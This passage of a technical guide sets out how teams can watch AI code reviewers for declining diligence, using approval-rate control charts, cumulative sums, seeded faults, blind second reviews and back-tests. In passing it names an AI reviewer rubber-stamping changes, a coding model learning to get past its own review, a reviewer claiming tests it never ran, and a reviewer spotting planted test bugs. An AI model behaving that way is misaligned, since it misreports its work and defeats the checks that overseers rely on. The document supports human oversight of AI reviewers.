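Four companies have published statistics on AI reviewers in everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues report them for OpenAI's Codex reviewer, and *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers the system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs on its own projects. The other statistics come from GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A dash marks a figure missing from the company's account.

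| Reviewer | How often it comments | Findings per review | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | – | – |
| Cloudflare | – | 1.2 | 3 min 39 s (median) |
| GitHub | 71% of reviews | 5.1 | – |
| Anthropic | 54% of pull requests | 0.5 for under 50 changed lines, 7.5 for over 1,000 | about 20 min (average) |

These figures are not approval rates. If every review without comments counted as an approval, the approval rate would be 64% for OpenAI's reviewer, 46% for Anthropic's and 29% for GitHub's. Much of that spread probably comes from what each company wants its reviewer to mention. On GitHub, for example, OpenAI's reviewer reports only issues in its two highest priority classes.

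A reviewer can also approve a change while commenting on it. At Cloudflare, up to seven specialised agents look for different kinds of problem, and a coordinating agent combines their findings and gives the verdict. Its instructions deliberately favour approval, so it still approves an otherwise clean change that has one warning. The system withholds approval when several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and it blocks the merge when there is a critical finding.

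Cloudflare's breakdown lists 7,425 critical findings in 131,246 review runs, so those findings can have blocked at most about 6% of runs. That suggests a high approval rate but doesn't establish one, because groups of warnings can also prevent approval, and the breakdown adds up to 145,207 findings while the text gives a total of 159,103. Each change also went through an average of 2.7 runs, so even an exact approval rate across all runs wouldn't show how often changes are approved on their first review.

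The mix of pull request sizes matters as much as the reviewer's settings. Anthropic reports that its reviewer has findings on 31% of pull requests with under 50 changed lines and 84% of those with over 1,000. Suppose two projects use this reviewer and have only these two sizes of pull request. It will comment on about 42% of pull requests in a project where 20% are large, and about 58% in one where half are large. A threshold that suits one project would therefore be wrong for the other.

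A team therefore needs its own baseline, drawn from first-pass verdicts in a period when it had separate evidence that the reviewer was working, such as a test with seeded faults. Otherwise it may record a rubber-stamping reviewer's rate as normal. The baseline should exclude unfinished reviews and approvals forced by a person. Cloudflare's engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", which they did on 288 merge requests (pull requests), or 0.6% of the total.

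The baseline should then stay fixed until the team has a good reason to change it. If the team recalculates it from the last few weeks, a slow decline in checking will shift the baseline too and may never trigger a warning.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a rate over time and marks the range that it would normally stay within by chance. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. For an approval rate *A* and *n* reviews a week, the usual limits are:

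*A ± 3√(A(1 − A)/n)*

The square root is the standard deviation of the weekly rate, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. The hypothetical reviewer from the first section approves 78% of changes. With 200 reviews a week, the standard deviation is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200), or 2.93 percentage points, so the upper limit is 78 + 3 × 2.93, or 86.8%. If nothing changes, the weekly rate will exceed that limit by chance about once in a thousand weeks.

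If the reviewer's catch rate halves and its approval rate rises to 85%, the new average is still below the limit. The chart then gives a warning only in weeks when random variation pushes the approval rate above the limit. This happens in roughly one week in four, so the team waits about four weeks on average for a warning.

The chart works much worse for the previous section's competent reviewer of better code, who approves 94.6% of changes. The upper limit is 99.4%, so the chart gives a warning only in a week with at most one rejection. If this reviewer's catch rate halves, the approval rate rises only to 96.4%. Each week then has about a 0.5% chance of triggering a warning, and the average wait for one is 198 weeks, or nearly four years.

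Small teams may get no upper warning, because the calculated limit can be above 100%. To keep it below 100%, a team with approval rate *A* needs more than 9*A* ÷ (1 − *A*) reviews in each period, which means at least 32 reviews at a rate of 78% and 158 at 94.6%. A team with 40 reviews a week and a rate of 94.6% would have to plot its figures monthly.

The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent of each other. If a coding agent submits thirty similar changes in one afternoon, the reviewer will probably treat them alike, and the weekly rate will swing more than the formula predicts. The team can check this by comparing the actual variation during the baseline period with the calculated standard deviation. If the variation is larger, the team should widen the limits or count each batch of similar changes once.

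### Cumulative sums

A control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores a series of weeks that are all slightly too lenient. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the small differences. It suits the reviewer with the 94.6% approval rate, which normally rejects 10.8 of 200 changes a week. With half its catch rate, it would reject 7.3. The team picks a reference number about halfway between, here 9, and updates a running total each week:

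*new total = old total + 9 − rejections*

If the result is negative, the team sets the total to zero. A careful reviewer usually rejects more than nine changes a week, which keeps the total near zero, while a reviewer that has become lenient makes it climb. In this invented example, the team has chosen to investigate when the total reaches 10:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
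|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 8 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

The total crosses the threshold in week 6, although none of the weeks comes close to the control chart's limit.

A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but gives more false warnings. The averages below assume 200 independent reviews a week and a running total that is at zero when the catch rate halves.

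| Rule | Average wait after the catch rate halves | Average time between false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, usual limit (one rejection or none) | 198 weeks | about 100 years |
| Control chart, tighter limit (three rejections or fewer) | 16 weeks | about 4 years |
| Cumulative sum, threshold of 10 | 6 weeks | about 4 years |
| Cumulative sum, threshold of 5 | 3 weeks | about 6 months |

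The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because both rules give a false warning about once every four years. The cumulative sum detects the decline in 6 weeks rather than 16.

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 brings the warning forward by about three more weeks. In this example, 10 of the 200 weekly changes are defective. The reviewer normally approves 3 of them but approves 6.5 after its catch rate halves, so a three-week delay lets through about ten extra defective changes. Whether avoiding that is worth two false warnings a year depends on how much harm those changes do and how long each investigation takes.

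A cumulative sum has to be set up to detect a particular size of shift. If the reviewer starts approving everything, the total rises by nine a week and passes the warning threshold of 10 in the second week. But if the catch rate falls only from 70% to 60%, the reviewer still rejects about ten code changes a week, which is more than the reference number, so a warning may take a long time to come.

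### Runs of approvals

By counting consecutive approvals, a team can notice that a reviewer has stopped rejecting anything before the end of the week. At an approval rate of 78%, the probability that the next twenty verdicts are all approvals is 0.78 to the power of 20, or 0.7%. At 94.6% it is 33%, so the same run is almost no evidence that the reviewer has changed.

Even the 0.7% understates the chance of a false warning if the team watches continuously, because a run can start at any review. A reviewer with a steady 78% approval rate will produce twenty straight approvals about once every 650 reviews. For a team with 200 reviews a week, that is a false warning roughly every three weeks. If the team waits for 40 straight approvals, false warnings drop to about one every nine years. With a 94.6% approval rate, the team would need to wait for about 150 straight approvals to make false warnings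 similarly rare.

Limits on consecutive approvals are best at catching complete breakdowns. In Zhang and colleagues' study of an ordering agent, nobody had connected the model's quality notes to the gate, so the notes could not fail a conversation. If a code reviewer that normally approves 78% of changes broke in that way, a limit of 40 straight approvals would expose the fault within about a day at 200 reviews a week. The limit is much less useful for a reviewer that still rejects some changes, since each rejection restarts the count.

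### Other signals in the review log

A warning from any of these charts does not show whether the reviewer or the code has changed. The review log usually contains other information that can help determine which, though each item can mislead.

| Signal | What might suggest less checking | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by size and risk | The reviewer approves large or risky changes as readily as small ones | The large changes are mostly generated files |
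| Findings per review | The number drops while changes stay the same size | A new prompt asks only for severe faults |
| Findings that lead to an edit | Authors act on fewer of them | Authors are in a hurry, or disagree about style |
| Code cited | Reviews would fit almost any change | The change is sound and there is little to cite |
| Files opened | The reviewer reads only the diff | The diff contains everything it needs |
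| Tests run | The reviewer stops running code | The changes affect only documentation |
| Time spent | Reviews become much shorter | A faster model or a less busy server |

The approval rate by size and risk is probably the most useful statistic, because it also corrects for shifts in the mix of changes submitted. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of small changes and 70% of large ones. If 40% of changes are large, its overall approval rate is 85%. If the share of large changes falls to 20%, the overall rate rises to 90%, even though the reviewer treats each group as before. Plotting the two groups separately avoids this false warning. It also shows when a reviewer has started approving large changes too readily while the team submits fewer of them, which the overall rate could hide.

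Osmani (2026) warns in *Agentic Code Review* that people tend either to reject a very large pull request outright or to rubber-stamp it. Reviewing agents may behave differently, so a team should check its own approval rates for large changes. Size is also an imperfect measure of risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its login system. Cloudflare's reviewer gives every change to security-related files a full review, whatever its size. A team could use a similar rule to group changes when it calculates approval rates.

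The number of findings per review depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Cloudflare deliberately keeps its average low by telling each agent what not to report, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. A rubber-stamping reviewer could keep its average up by adding a few trivial suggestions to every approval, so a team should count severe findings separately.

How often code authors act on a reviewer's findings is some evidence of the findings' quality. At OpenAI, they act on 46% of comments on code written by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written code. OpenAI compares these rates partly to watch for a model that learns to get past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues call the comparison a practical proxy, because no clean direct measurement exists, and acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now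 in usage metrics API* (2026), administrators can similarly compare how many suggestions of each type its reviewer posts with how many of them developers apply.

However, this signal covers only faults that the reviewer reported. A reviewer that makes one excellent comment a month and misses everything else would score 100%. The signal also depends on who reads the comments, since a coding agent may carry out every suggestion, good or bad. Complaints are no better as a measure. Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but engineers may not bother to mark wrong findings that they ignore.

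The files a reviewer opened and the tests it ran show what it did rather than what it wrote, but they are better evidence of a careless review than of a careful one. If a change depends on a permission check in another file and the reviewer never opened that file, it can't have confirmed that the check exists. Opening the file doesn't show that the reviewer checked it well, since strong models on CRBugBench often missed the bug in a file they had opened. Running tests can also show little if the reviewer only repeats the author's tests. In the shop example, rerunning the 45-order test wouldn't reveal the empty page that appears with 40 orders.

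A script can confirm that a cited line exists in the version under review. Approvals without findings need different evidence, such as a short list of the inputs the reviewer tried and the results. This list is useful only if the team checks it against the log, because a model can list inputs it never ran.

Review time is meaningful only when compared with the same reviewer's past times. Anthropic's reviewer takes about five times as long as Cloudflare's, but the two use different models and numbers of agents, so the difference doesn't measure how careful they are. GitHub reports that switching to a more advanced reasoning model increased review time by 16% and positive feedback by 6%, but a slow server can also make reviews longer without improving them. The number of tokens the reviewer generates depends less on server speed. A very low count can be a warning, since a third of the approvals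 that Claude Opus 5.5 gave without visible reasoning in Shen and colleagues' experiment were wrong.

The log doesn't include changes that skipped review, so a team should compare it with the list of merged changes. Osmani cites Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, as finding that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Those merges don't affect the approval rate because they have no verdict.

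A team that sets a separate alarm on each signal will get many false alarms. If seven independent signals each give a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the team will get at least one in 6.8% of weeks, or three to four times a year. The team would do better to set alarms on one or two signals and check the others after an alarm.

### A precedent in data protection law

The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, takes a similar approach to people who check automated decisions. Its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* concerns decisions with serious effects on individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan. If a company says that a person makes the final decision and an AI system only advises, the ICO tells it to analyse how often, and why, its reviewers accept or reject the system's output.

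The guidance treats it as a warning when monitoring reports show that reviewers routinely agree with the system. Agreement alone isn't enough for the decisions to count as fully automated, but they may if the reviewers also "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" the system's outputs. The guidance sets no percentage above which agreement becomes suspicious, but it tells organisations to set target levels for risk and to act quickly when results go beyond them, for example by temporarily increasing human scrutiny.

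This guidance supports using an approval rate together with evidence of how the reviewer reached its verdicts. It applies to code review only by analogy, because it concerns human reviewers and personal data.

The law behind the guidance has changed, but it still depends on whether a person is really involved in the decision. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO has been rewriting its advice to match, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft dated 31 March. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires a person to assess every decision and does not accept occasional spot checks. The same distinction is useful for code review. Rechecking a sample of approvals can show whether a reviewer is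 working, but it doesn't protect the project from faulty changes outside the sample.

### What to do after a warning

The team should first stop merging changes automatically on the reviewer's approval, because every further approval may let through a bug. People can approve changes in the meantime, but 200 changes a week at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours a week, which few teams could keep up. A team that can't spare the time might hold back only the changes that affect payments, permissions or customers' data, and postpone any that aren't urgent.

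It should then have people review a random sample of the agent's recently approved changes. If engineers choose the changes themselves, they will tend to pick suspicious ones and overestimate the problem. The previous section gave three explanations for a rise in the approval rate from 78% to 85%, and each predicts a different number of defects among 100 approved changes.

| Explanation | Defective changes expected in the sample | If people find only 70% of them |
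|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's catch rate halved | 15 | 11 |
| The reviewer raised fewer false alarms | 7 | 5 |
| The coding agent wrote better code | 3 | 2 |

Fifteen defects would point clearly to a worse reviewer, and two or three to better code. Ten would be hard to interpret because chance can easily move the count by three or four. In that case, the team would need a larger sample. It also helps to mix in some approvals from before the warning without telling the people who check them, who might otherwise look harder for faults in the recent changes because they expect more there.

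While people work through the sample, someone else can look for what changed. Pan's *AI Code Review Drift* lists five parts of an AI reviewer that can change separately: the prompt, the model, the examples in the prompt, the project documents it retrieves, and the test set the team validates it with. The essay offers arguments rather than measurements, but the list is a good starting point. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and small edits to a prompt can add up to a different standard that nobody has read in full.

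In Cloudflare's system, the model can change without anyone editing the reviewer. If Claude Opus 4.7 is overloaded, the system switches to Opus 4.6, and a central setting can disable a whole provider within seconds. These switches keep reviews running during an outage, but a team with a similar arrangement should record which model produced each verdict. Cloudflare's system also stops agents that exceed their time limit, so the team should record which specialised agents finished and shouldn't count a review as full if its security agent was stopped.

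A change in the rules can also move the approval rate. In another post, Cloudflare explains that its reviewer treats violations of an approved engineering standard as recommendations. Once the company enforces the standard, violating a mandatory requirement can keep a code change from being approved. The approval rate could then drop overnight even though the code and the reviewer's skill are the same. Marking the dates of rule changes on the control chart saves an investigation later.

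If no setting has changed, the team should look at the workload. The coding agent may have a new model, or the project may have moved from new features to small repairs. Rerunning the current reviewer on a few hundred changes from the baseline period helps show whether the code or the reviewer is different. If the reviewer still approves about 78% of them, the new code is probably different, but if it approves 85%, the reviewer has changed. The rerun must use each change exactly as first submitted, with the project's files as they stood then, and leave out later comments and fixes, which would reveal the correct verdict.

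None of these checks measures the catch rate directly, so the team should confirm it with seeded faults before automatic merging resumes. The team can then set a new baseline if the investigation found a harmless reason for the shift. If the reviewer got worse, the team should restore it and keep the old baseline.

### Rejection quotas

A simpler response to a high approval rate would be to set a rejection quota. For example, the prompt could require the reviewer to reject 22% of changes, the share that the original reviewer rejected. This would return the approval rate to 78% without making the reviewer any better at telling sound code from defective code.

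A quota would also make the rate useless as a warning. The rate normally varies because the reviewer responds to the code, but under a quota it stays at 78% whether the reviewer checks carefully or picks changes at random. The control chart would be flat and the cumulative sum would stay near zero however many bugs the reviewer approved.

A rejection quota forces even a perfect reviewer to give wrong verdicts whenever the defect rate differs from the quota. With a quota of 22 rejections per 100 changes, the reviewer has to reject 17 sound changes if only 5 are defective. If 40 are defective, it has to approve 18 of them. A minimum number of findings per review causes a similar problem, because a reviewer that finds too few real faults has to invent some or report trivial ones.

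Telling the reviewer that it has been approving too much is a milder form of the same mistake. In Jin and Chen's experiment, a more demanding prompt made GPT-4o reject many more correct programs but hardly any additional buggy ones. Such an instruction would lower the approval rate, and the team might conclude that it had solved the problem.

A team can safely set a quota for its own checking, such as having people re-examine a random 5% of approved changes, because the quota leaves them free to find any number of faults.

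## Testing the reviewer with known bugs and later outcomes

A team can't work out a reviewer's catch rate from its approval rate unless it also knows how much of the code is defective. The team can instead test the reviewer directly by planting bugs for it to find, having people re-examine a random sample of the reviewer's decisions, tracing escaped defects back to the reviews that approved them, and rerunning the reviewer on the changes that caused those defects.

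### Planting a bug

A seeded fault is a known bug that someone puts into a change on purpose. In the online shop, an engineer could restore the old formula in the corrected page-count function and submit the change with an ordinary title and description. A working reviewer should reject it and explain that 40 orders produce an empty third page.

Old bug fixes are a good source of seeded faults, because reversing a fix restores a mistake that somebody made. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) generates bugs by learning from real fixes in reverse. People preferred these bugs to ones from a model that was simply told to alter working code. But the method creates repair tasks for coding agents, so this isn't evidence of how well reviewers catch such bugs.

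Engineers can also invent bugs. When contractors planted bugs to train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A team shouldn't filter its planted bugs with the reviewer it is testing, because keeping only the bugs that the reviewer tends to miss would make its catch rate look too low.

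Each seeded bug needs a test, hidden from the reviewer, that the correct version passes and the faulty version fails. Without this check, the supposed bug may be harmless. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review small hardware designs, initially using 120 pairs of one correct and one faulty version. In six pairs, the "faulty" version behaved the same as the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses.

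Seeded faults are safest in a separate copy of the repository that can't merge or release anything. The reviewer there needs the same model, prompt, settings and files as the live one; otherwise, the test measures a different reviewer. The team should keep the list of seeded faults where the reviewer can't read it, and exclude changes used in the test from the reviewer's approval rate.

### Counting a catch

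For each seeded fault, the team should also submit the correct version of the same change in a separate session. If the reviewer rejects 14 of 20 faulty versions and 2 of 20 correct ones, it is responding to the fault. If it rejects 14 of each, it rejects such changes whether or not they contain the fault.

A rejection should count as a catch only if one of the findings identifies the planted fault. Otherwise, a reviewer that rejects 22% of changes at random would appear to catch 22% of planted faults. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Across all twelve models, 94% of correct detections cited the real fault, so this check matters most for weak reviewers. The approval-rate formula uses the share of faulty changes rejected for any reason, so the team should record that share as well as the share of faults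 caught.

Whoever plants the bug should write down what is wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues found that people rating critiques agreed with each other more when they had such a description. An AI judge can check whether the reviewer's comment matches the description, but Mahmud found that two judges rated explanations from their own model families more favourably, one of them by up to 9 percentage points. Using a judge from a different family than the reviewer, and having a person check the doubtful cases, reduces this risk.

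### How much 20 seeded faults can prove

Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded faults, or 70%. Its long-run catch rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate *r* from *n* faults, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

*centre = (r + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

*margin = z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

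For 14 of 20, the centre is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. More faults narrow it slowly:

| Seeded faults caught | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 42 of 60 | 70% | 57–80% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63–76% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

In the last row, this method works better than the simpler formula *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which would give a margin of zero and imply that the reviewer never misses anything.

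A small test can still detect a breakdown. A reviewer that normally catches 70% of seeded faults would miss five in a row only about once in 400 tries, so five straight misses are good evidence that it has stopped checking. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would take hundreds of seeded faults.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the planted bugs are easier to catch than the project's real ones, the estimated detection rate will be too high, and testing more planted bugs will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

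### Are planted bugs easier to catch?

Artificial bugs can be easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud compared two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs: real mistakes by code-writing models, and artificial bugs made by changing a single operation, such as flipping a comparison. The twelve reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a flipped comparison is easier to spot because it is a single symbol that looks wrong, while a model's own mistake is part of code it wrote to look right. The designs were at most 134 lines long and the reviewers couldn't run them, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary software.

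*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Its best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 changes with injected bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. But the median real diff was 117 lines long, compared with 5 for the artificial ones. The real pull requests were bug fixes, and the answer key treated the lines each fix removed or changed as bugs. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of using artificial bugs.

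McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs, which people found harder to catch than a set of ChatGPT's natural mistakes. The natural mistakes were an easy set because a person had already noticed each one. Planted bugs can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, depending on who makes them and which real bugs they are compared with. A team can check how hard its own planted bugs are by also testing the reviewer on some real escaped defects.

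### Fake weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have used a similar test for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. At many airports, European Union rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

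In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied one European airport, where officers caught 88% of the fake threats. They had 51 officers rate 600 of the images and estimated that 34% of the airport's fake threats looked wrong. Some cut through another object or lay at an odd angle, and others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. An officer who recognises a fake by its position gets credit for a catch without having searched properly.

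A reviewing agent may recognise seeded faults as tests, for instance if every test change only deletes one condition. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from untouched code, and found that small models struggled but larger ones did better. A team can make its tests harder to recognise by hiding each fault in a change of normal size.

The airport tests also show the need for careful records of results. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which limited how much the Transportation Security Administration could use them to improve training.

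One reason for the airport tests is that people miss more targets when they are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses in the first experiment on this rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people mainly become more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to distinguish it.

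Adding extra targets can counteract this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter T among Ls. Mixing in 50 trials that contained a T, and showing students its location after each trial, raised the share of the other Ts they found without adding false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, detection improved mostly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

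These experiments tested people, and their results may not apply to models. A model that reviews each change in a new session can't learn from earlier sound changes that bugs are rare. A reviewer that keeps notes between reviews, or handles many changes in one session, might. A team could test this by placing the same seeded faults after long and short runs of sound changes. The experiments with people are more relevant to those who check an agent's approvals, because most of those approvals are sound.

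### A second review of real decisions

Seeded faults test the reviewing agent only on bugs the team thought of. To find other bugs it misses, people can re-examine a random sample of its real decisions. They should review each change without seeing the agent's verdict or findings, because knowing that the agent approved it could make them less careful.

A sample of approvals alone gives the share of approved changes that are defective. To calculate the catch rate, the team also needs to know how many rejected changes were defective. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer from the first section handles 800 changes a month, approving 624 and rejecting 176. People re-examine 40 of each and find 3 defective changes among the approvals and 26 among the rejections.

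| | Changes | Defective in sample | Estimated defective in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 624 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 47 |
| Rejected | 176 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 114 |

The estimated catch rate is 114 ÷ (114 + 47), or 71%. It depends heavily on the three defects among the approvals. With one instead of three, the estimate would be 88%, and with six it would be 55%. People will also miss some bugs, especially subtle ones that the agent missed, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the estimate.

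The team can also test the human reviewers by including a few seeded faults in the sample they check. The reviewers' labels could also supply the small human-checked set that Jain and colleagues' correction for lenient judges requires.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Software testers used planted bugs long before AI reviewers existed. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If testers find 14 of 20 planted bugs and 21 real ones, they have presumably found about 70% of the real ones too. That implies 30 real bugs, 9 of them still hidden. The estimate assumes that planted and real bugs are equally hard to find, but Mahmud's results show that this assumption can be wrong.

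Capture–recapture avoids planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For code, two reviewers examine the same changes separately. Suppose the first finds 12 bugs, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs. If it finds half of all bugs, its own 10 are half of the total, which must be 20:

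*estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20*

Together they found 16 different bugs, so about four remain. The first reviewer found an estimated 60% of the total.

The calculation assumes that a bug the first reviewer found is no easier for the second to find than any other bug. This is false when the reviewers share blind spots. If the changes contain another 10 bugs that neither reviewer can recognise, the true total is 30, but the estimate stays at 20. The first reviewer then appears to find 60% of bugs when it finds 40%. In 19 of the 150 samples in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, none of the five models found anything, which suggests such blind spots exist.

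An estimate can also be too high. If three of the first reviewer's 12 bugs are imaginary, the correct calculation is 9 × 10 ÷ 6, or 15, so people need to verify the findings before making the estimate. Two reviewers that specialise in different bugs will have little overlap, which also inflates the estimate. Chance matters with numbers this small, since an overlap of five instead of six would raise the estimate from 20 to 24.

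### Tracing escaped defects

An escaped defect is strong evidence that a review missed something real, but it can take weeks to appear. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a bug that passed several human and automated code reviews as well as the company's tests. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

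Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release. Users had already been complaining about a separate change from 4 March, which reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, so the complaints looked like signs of one broad decline. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Because users take time to find bugs, a reviewer's recent record looks better than it is. Users have had months to find bugs in changes approved in January but only days to find bugs in changes approved last week. A fairer comparison counts only bugs reported within a fixed period after the merge, such as 90 days, and leaves out changes merged more recently than that.

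The team then has to identify the review that missed the bug. It can trace the lines that a fix edits back through the version history, as Yang and colleagues did for CRBugBench, but this often points to the wrong change. They used a language model to check 1,168 matches and removed 432 of them, or 37%. Tracing works especially poorly when the bug is missing code. An engineer might fix the shop's permission bug by adding a check without changing any existing line, which leaves no faulty line to trace. A person then has to work out which change should have included the check.

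Once the team finds the right review, it should record the reviewer's model, prompt and findings along with the bug. The team can't calculate a catch rate from the number of escaped bugs alone, because that count leaves out the bugs the reviewer caught. The count also depends on how many people use the product and how carefully the team monitors it.

### Rerunning the reviewer on old failures

In a back-test, a team runs a reviewer on a change that later caused a failure. Anthropic did this with its Code Review tool on the pull requests behind the reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then added support for extra repositories in code reviews.

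The result fits other evidence that stronger models and more context help, but it comes from a single bug. The postmortem doesn't state how many times Anthropic ran each model, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories. Engineers who already know the cause of a failure also know which repositories are relevant, but before a merge somebody has to guess.

Like the rerun of baseline changes in the previous section, a back-test must hide from the reviewer everything that came after the change, including later version history. The model may still have seen the fix to an open-source project during training. Testing on private code or recent failures reduces that risk.

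Verdicts vary by chance, so a team checking whether a new model is better than the old one should run each several times on the same changes.

A test set made up only of bugs that escaped review gives an unfairly low catch rate for the reviewer that missed them. Such a set is more useful for comparing reviewers, and the team should add bugs that the old reviewer caught, in case a new one misses them. The set should also include correct changes, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would pass.

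### What disagreement can prove without answers

All these tests require someone to establish which changes are defective. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, asks what a team can prove without that knowledge. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same work, they can't both be right.

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 changes and each rejects 22, with no overlap. They have the same approval rate but disagree on 44 changes. If each change has one correct verdict, one reviewer is wrong in every disagreement. Together they have made at least 44 mistakes, so at least one of them has made 22 or more.

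Corrada-Emmanuel extends this into an alarm. The team sets a minimum standard, and a program checks, for every possible number of defective changes, whether both reviewers could have met it. If no number works, at least one reviewer has fallen below the standard.

Suppose a team requires a reviewer to catch at least 70% of defective changes and reject at most 10% of sound ones. On the same 1,000 changes, one reviewer rejects 220 and another rejects 20. If at most 28 of the changes are defective, the first reviewer rejected at least 192 sound changes, which is more than 19% of the sound ones. If more than 28 are defective, the second reviewer caught less than 70% of them, because it rejected only 20 changes in total. At least one reviewer therefore failed to meet the requirements, but the team can't tell which from the rejection counts alone.

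In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, GPT-4 and a group of people compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. The paper concludes that they can't both have been right more than half the time in each of the three categories. But the published counts allow this, for instance if the correct choice was the first answer for 4 pairs, the second for 16 and a tie for 5. So the example doesn't trigger the alarm as claimed, although the logic behind the method holds.

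The alarm works even when reviewers make some of the same mistakes, because it doesn't depend on how their mistakes are related. But it can't confirm that reviewers who agree are right. For example, two reviewers that approve everything never disagree, so they would never trigger it on their own. A team can still compare a cheap second reviewer's verdicts with the main reviewer's to decide which changes people should look at first.

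### A monthly plan

A team with 800 reviews a month could combine these tests with the charts from the previous section.

| When | What the team does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Plots the approval rate on first-pass verdicts | Whether the reviewer or the code may have changed |
| Throughout the month | Submits 20 seeded faults and their 20 sound versions | The catch rate and false alarm rate on planted bugs |
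| Throughout the month | Has people re-examine 40 approvals and 40 rejections | How many bugs get through in real changes |
| End of the month | Traces newly reported bugs to their reviews | New cases for the back-test |
| Before any change of model or prompt | Reruns the back-test | Whether the new reviewer is better on old failures |

The second reviews take 20 hours a month (80 reviews at 15 minutes each). A team that doesn't have that much time could do fewer each month and combine the results over a quarter.

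The team also needs a rule for when to investigate missed seeded faults. If the reviewer normally catches 70%, the team could investigate whenever it catches nine or fewer of the 20. Chance alone would cause that in about 1.7% of months, or once in five years. If the catch rate halves to 35%, the rule would trigger an investigation in 88% of months. Unlike the approval rate, this test works equally well when very little of the submitted code is defective.

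Suppose the approval rate stays at 78% one month, so the charts show nothing unusual, but the reviewer catches only 8 of the 20 seeded faults, down from the usual 14, and rejects 4 of the 20 sound versions, up from 2. The two changes may have cancelled each other out in the approval rate.

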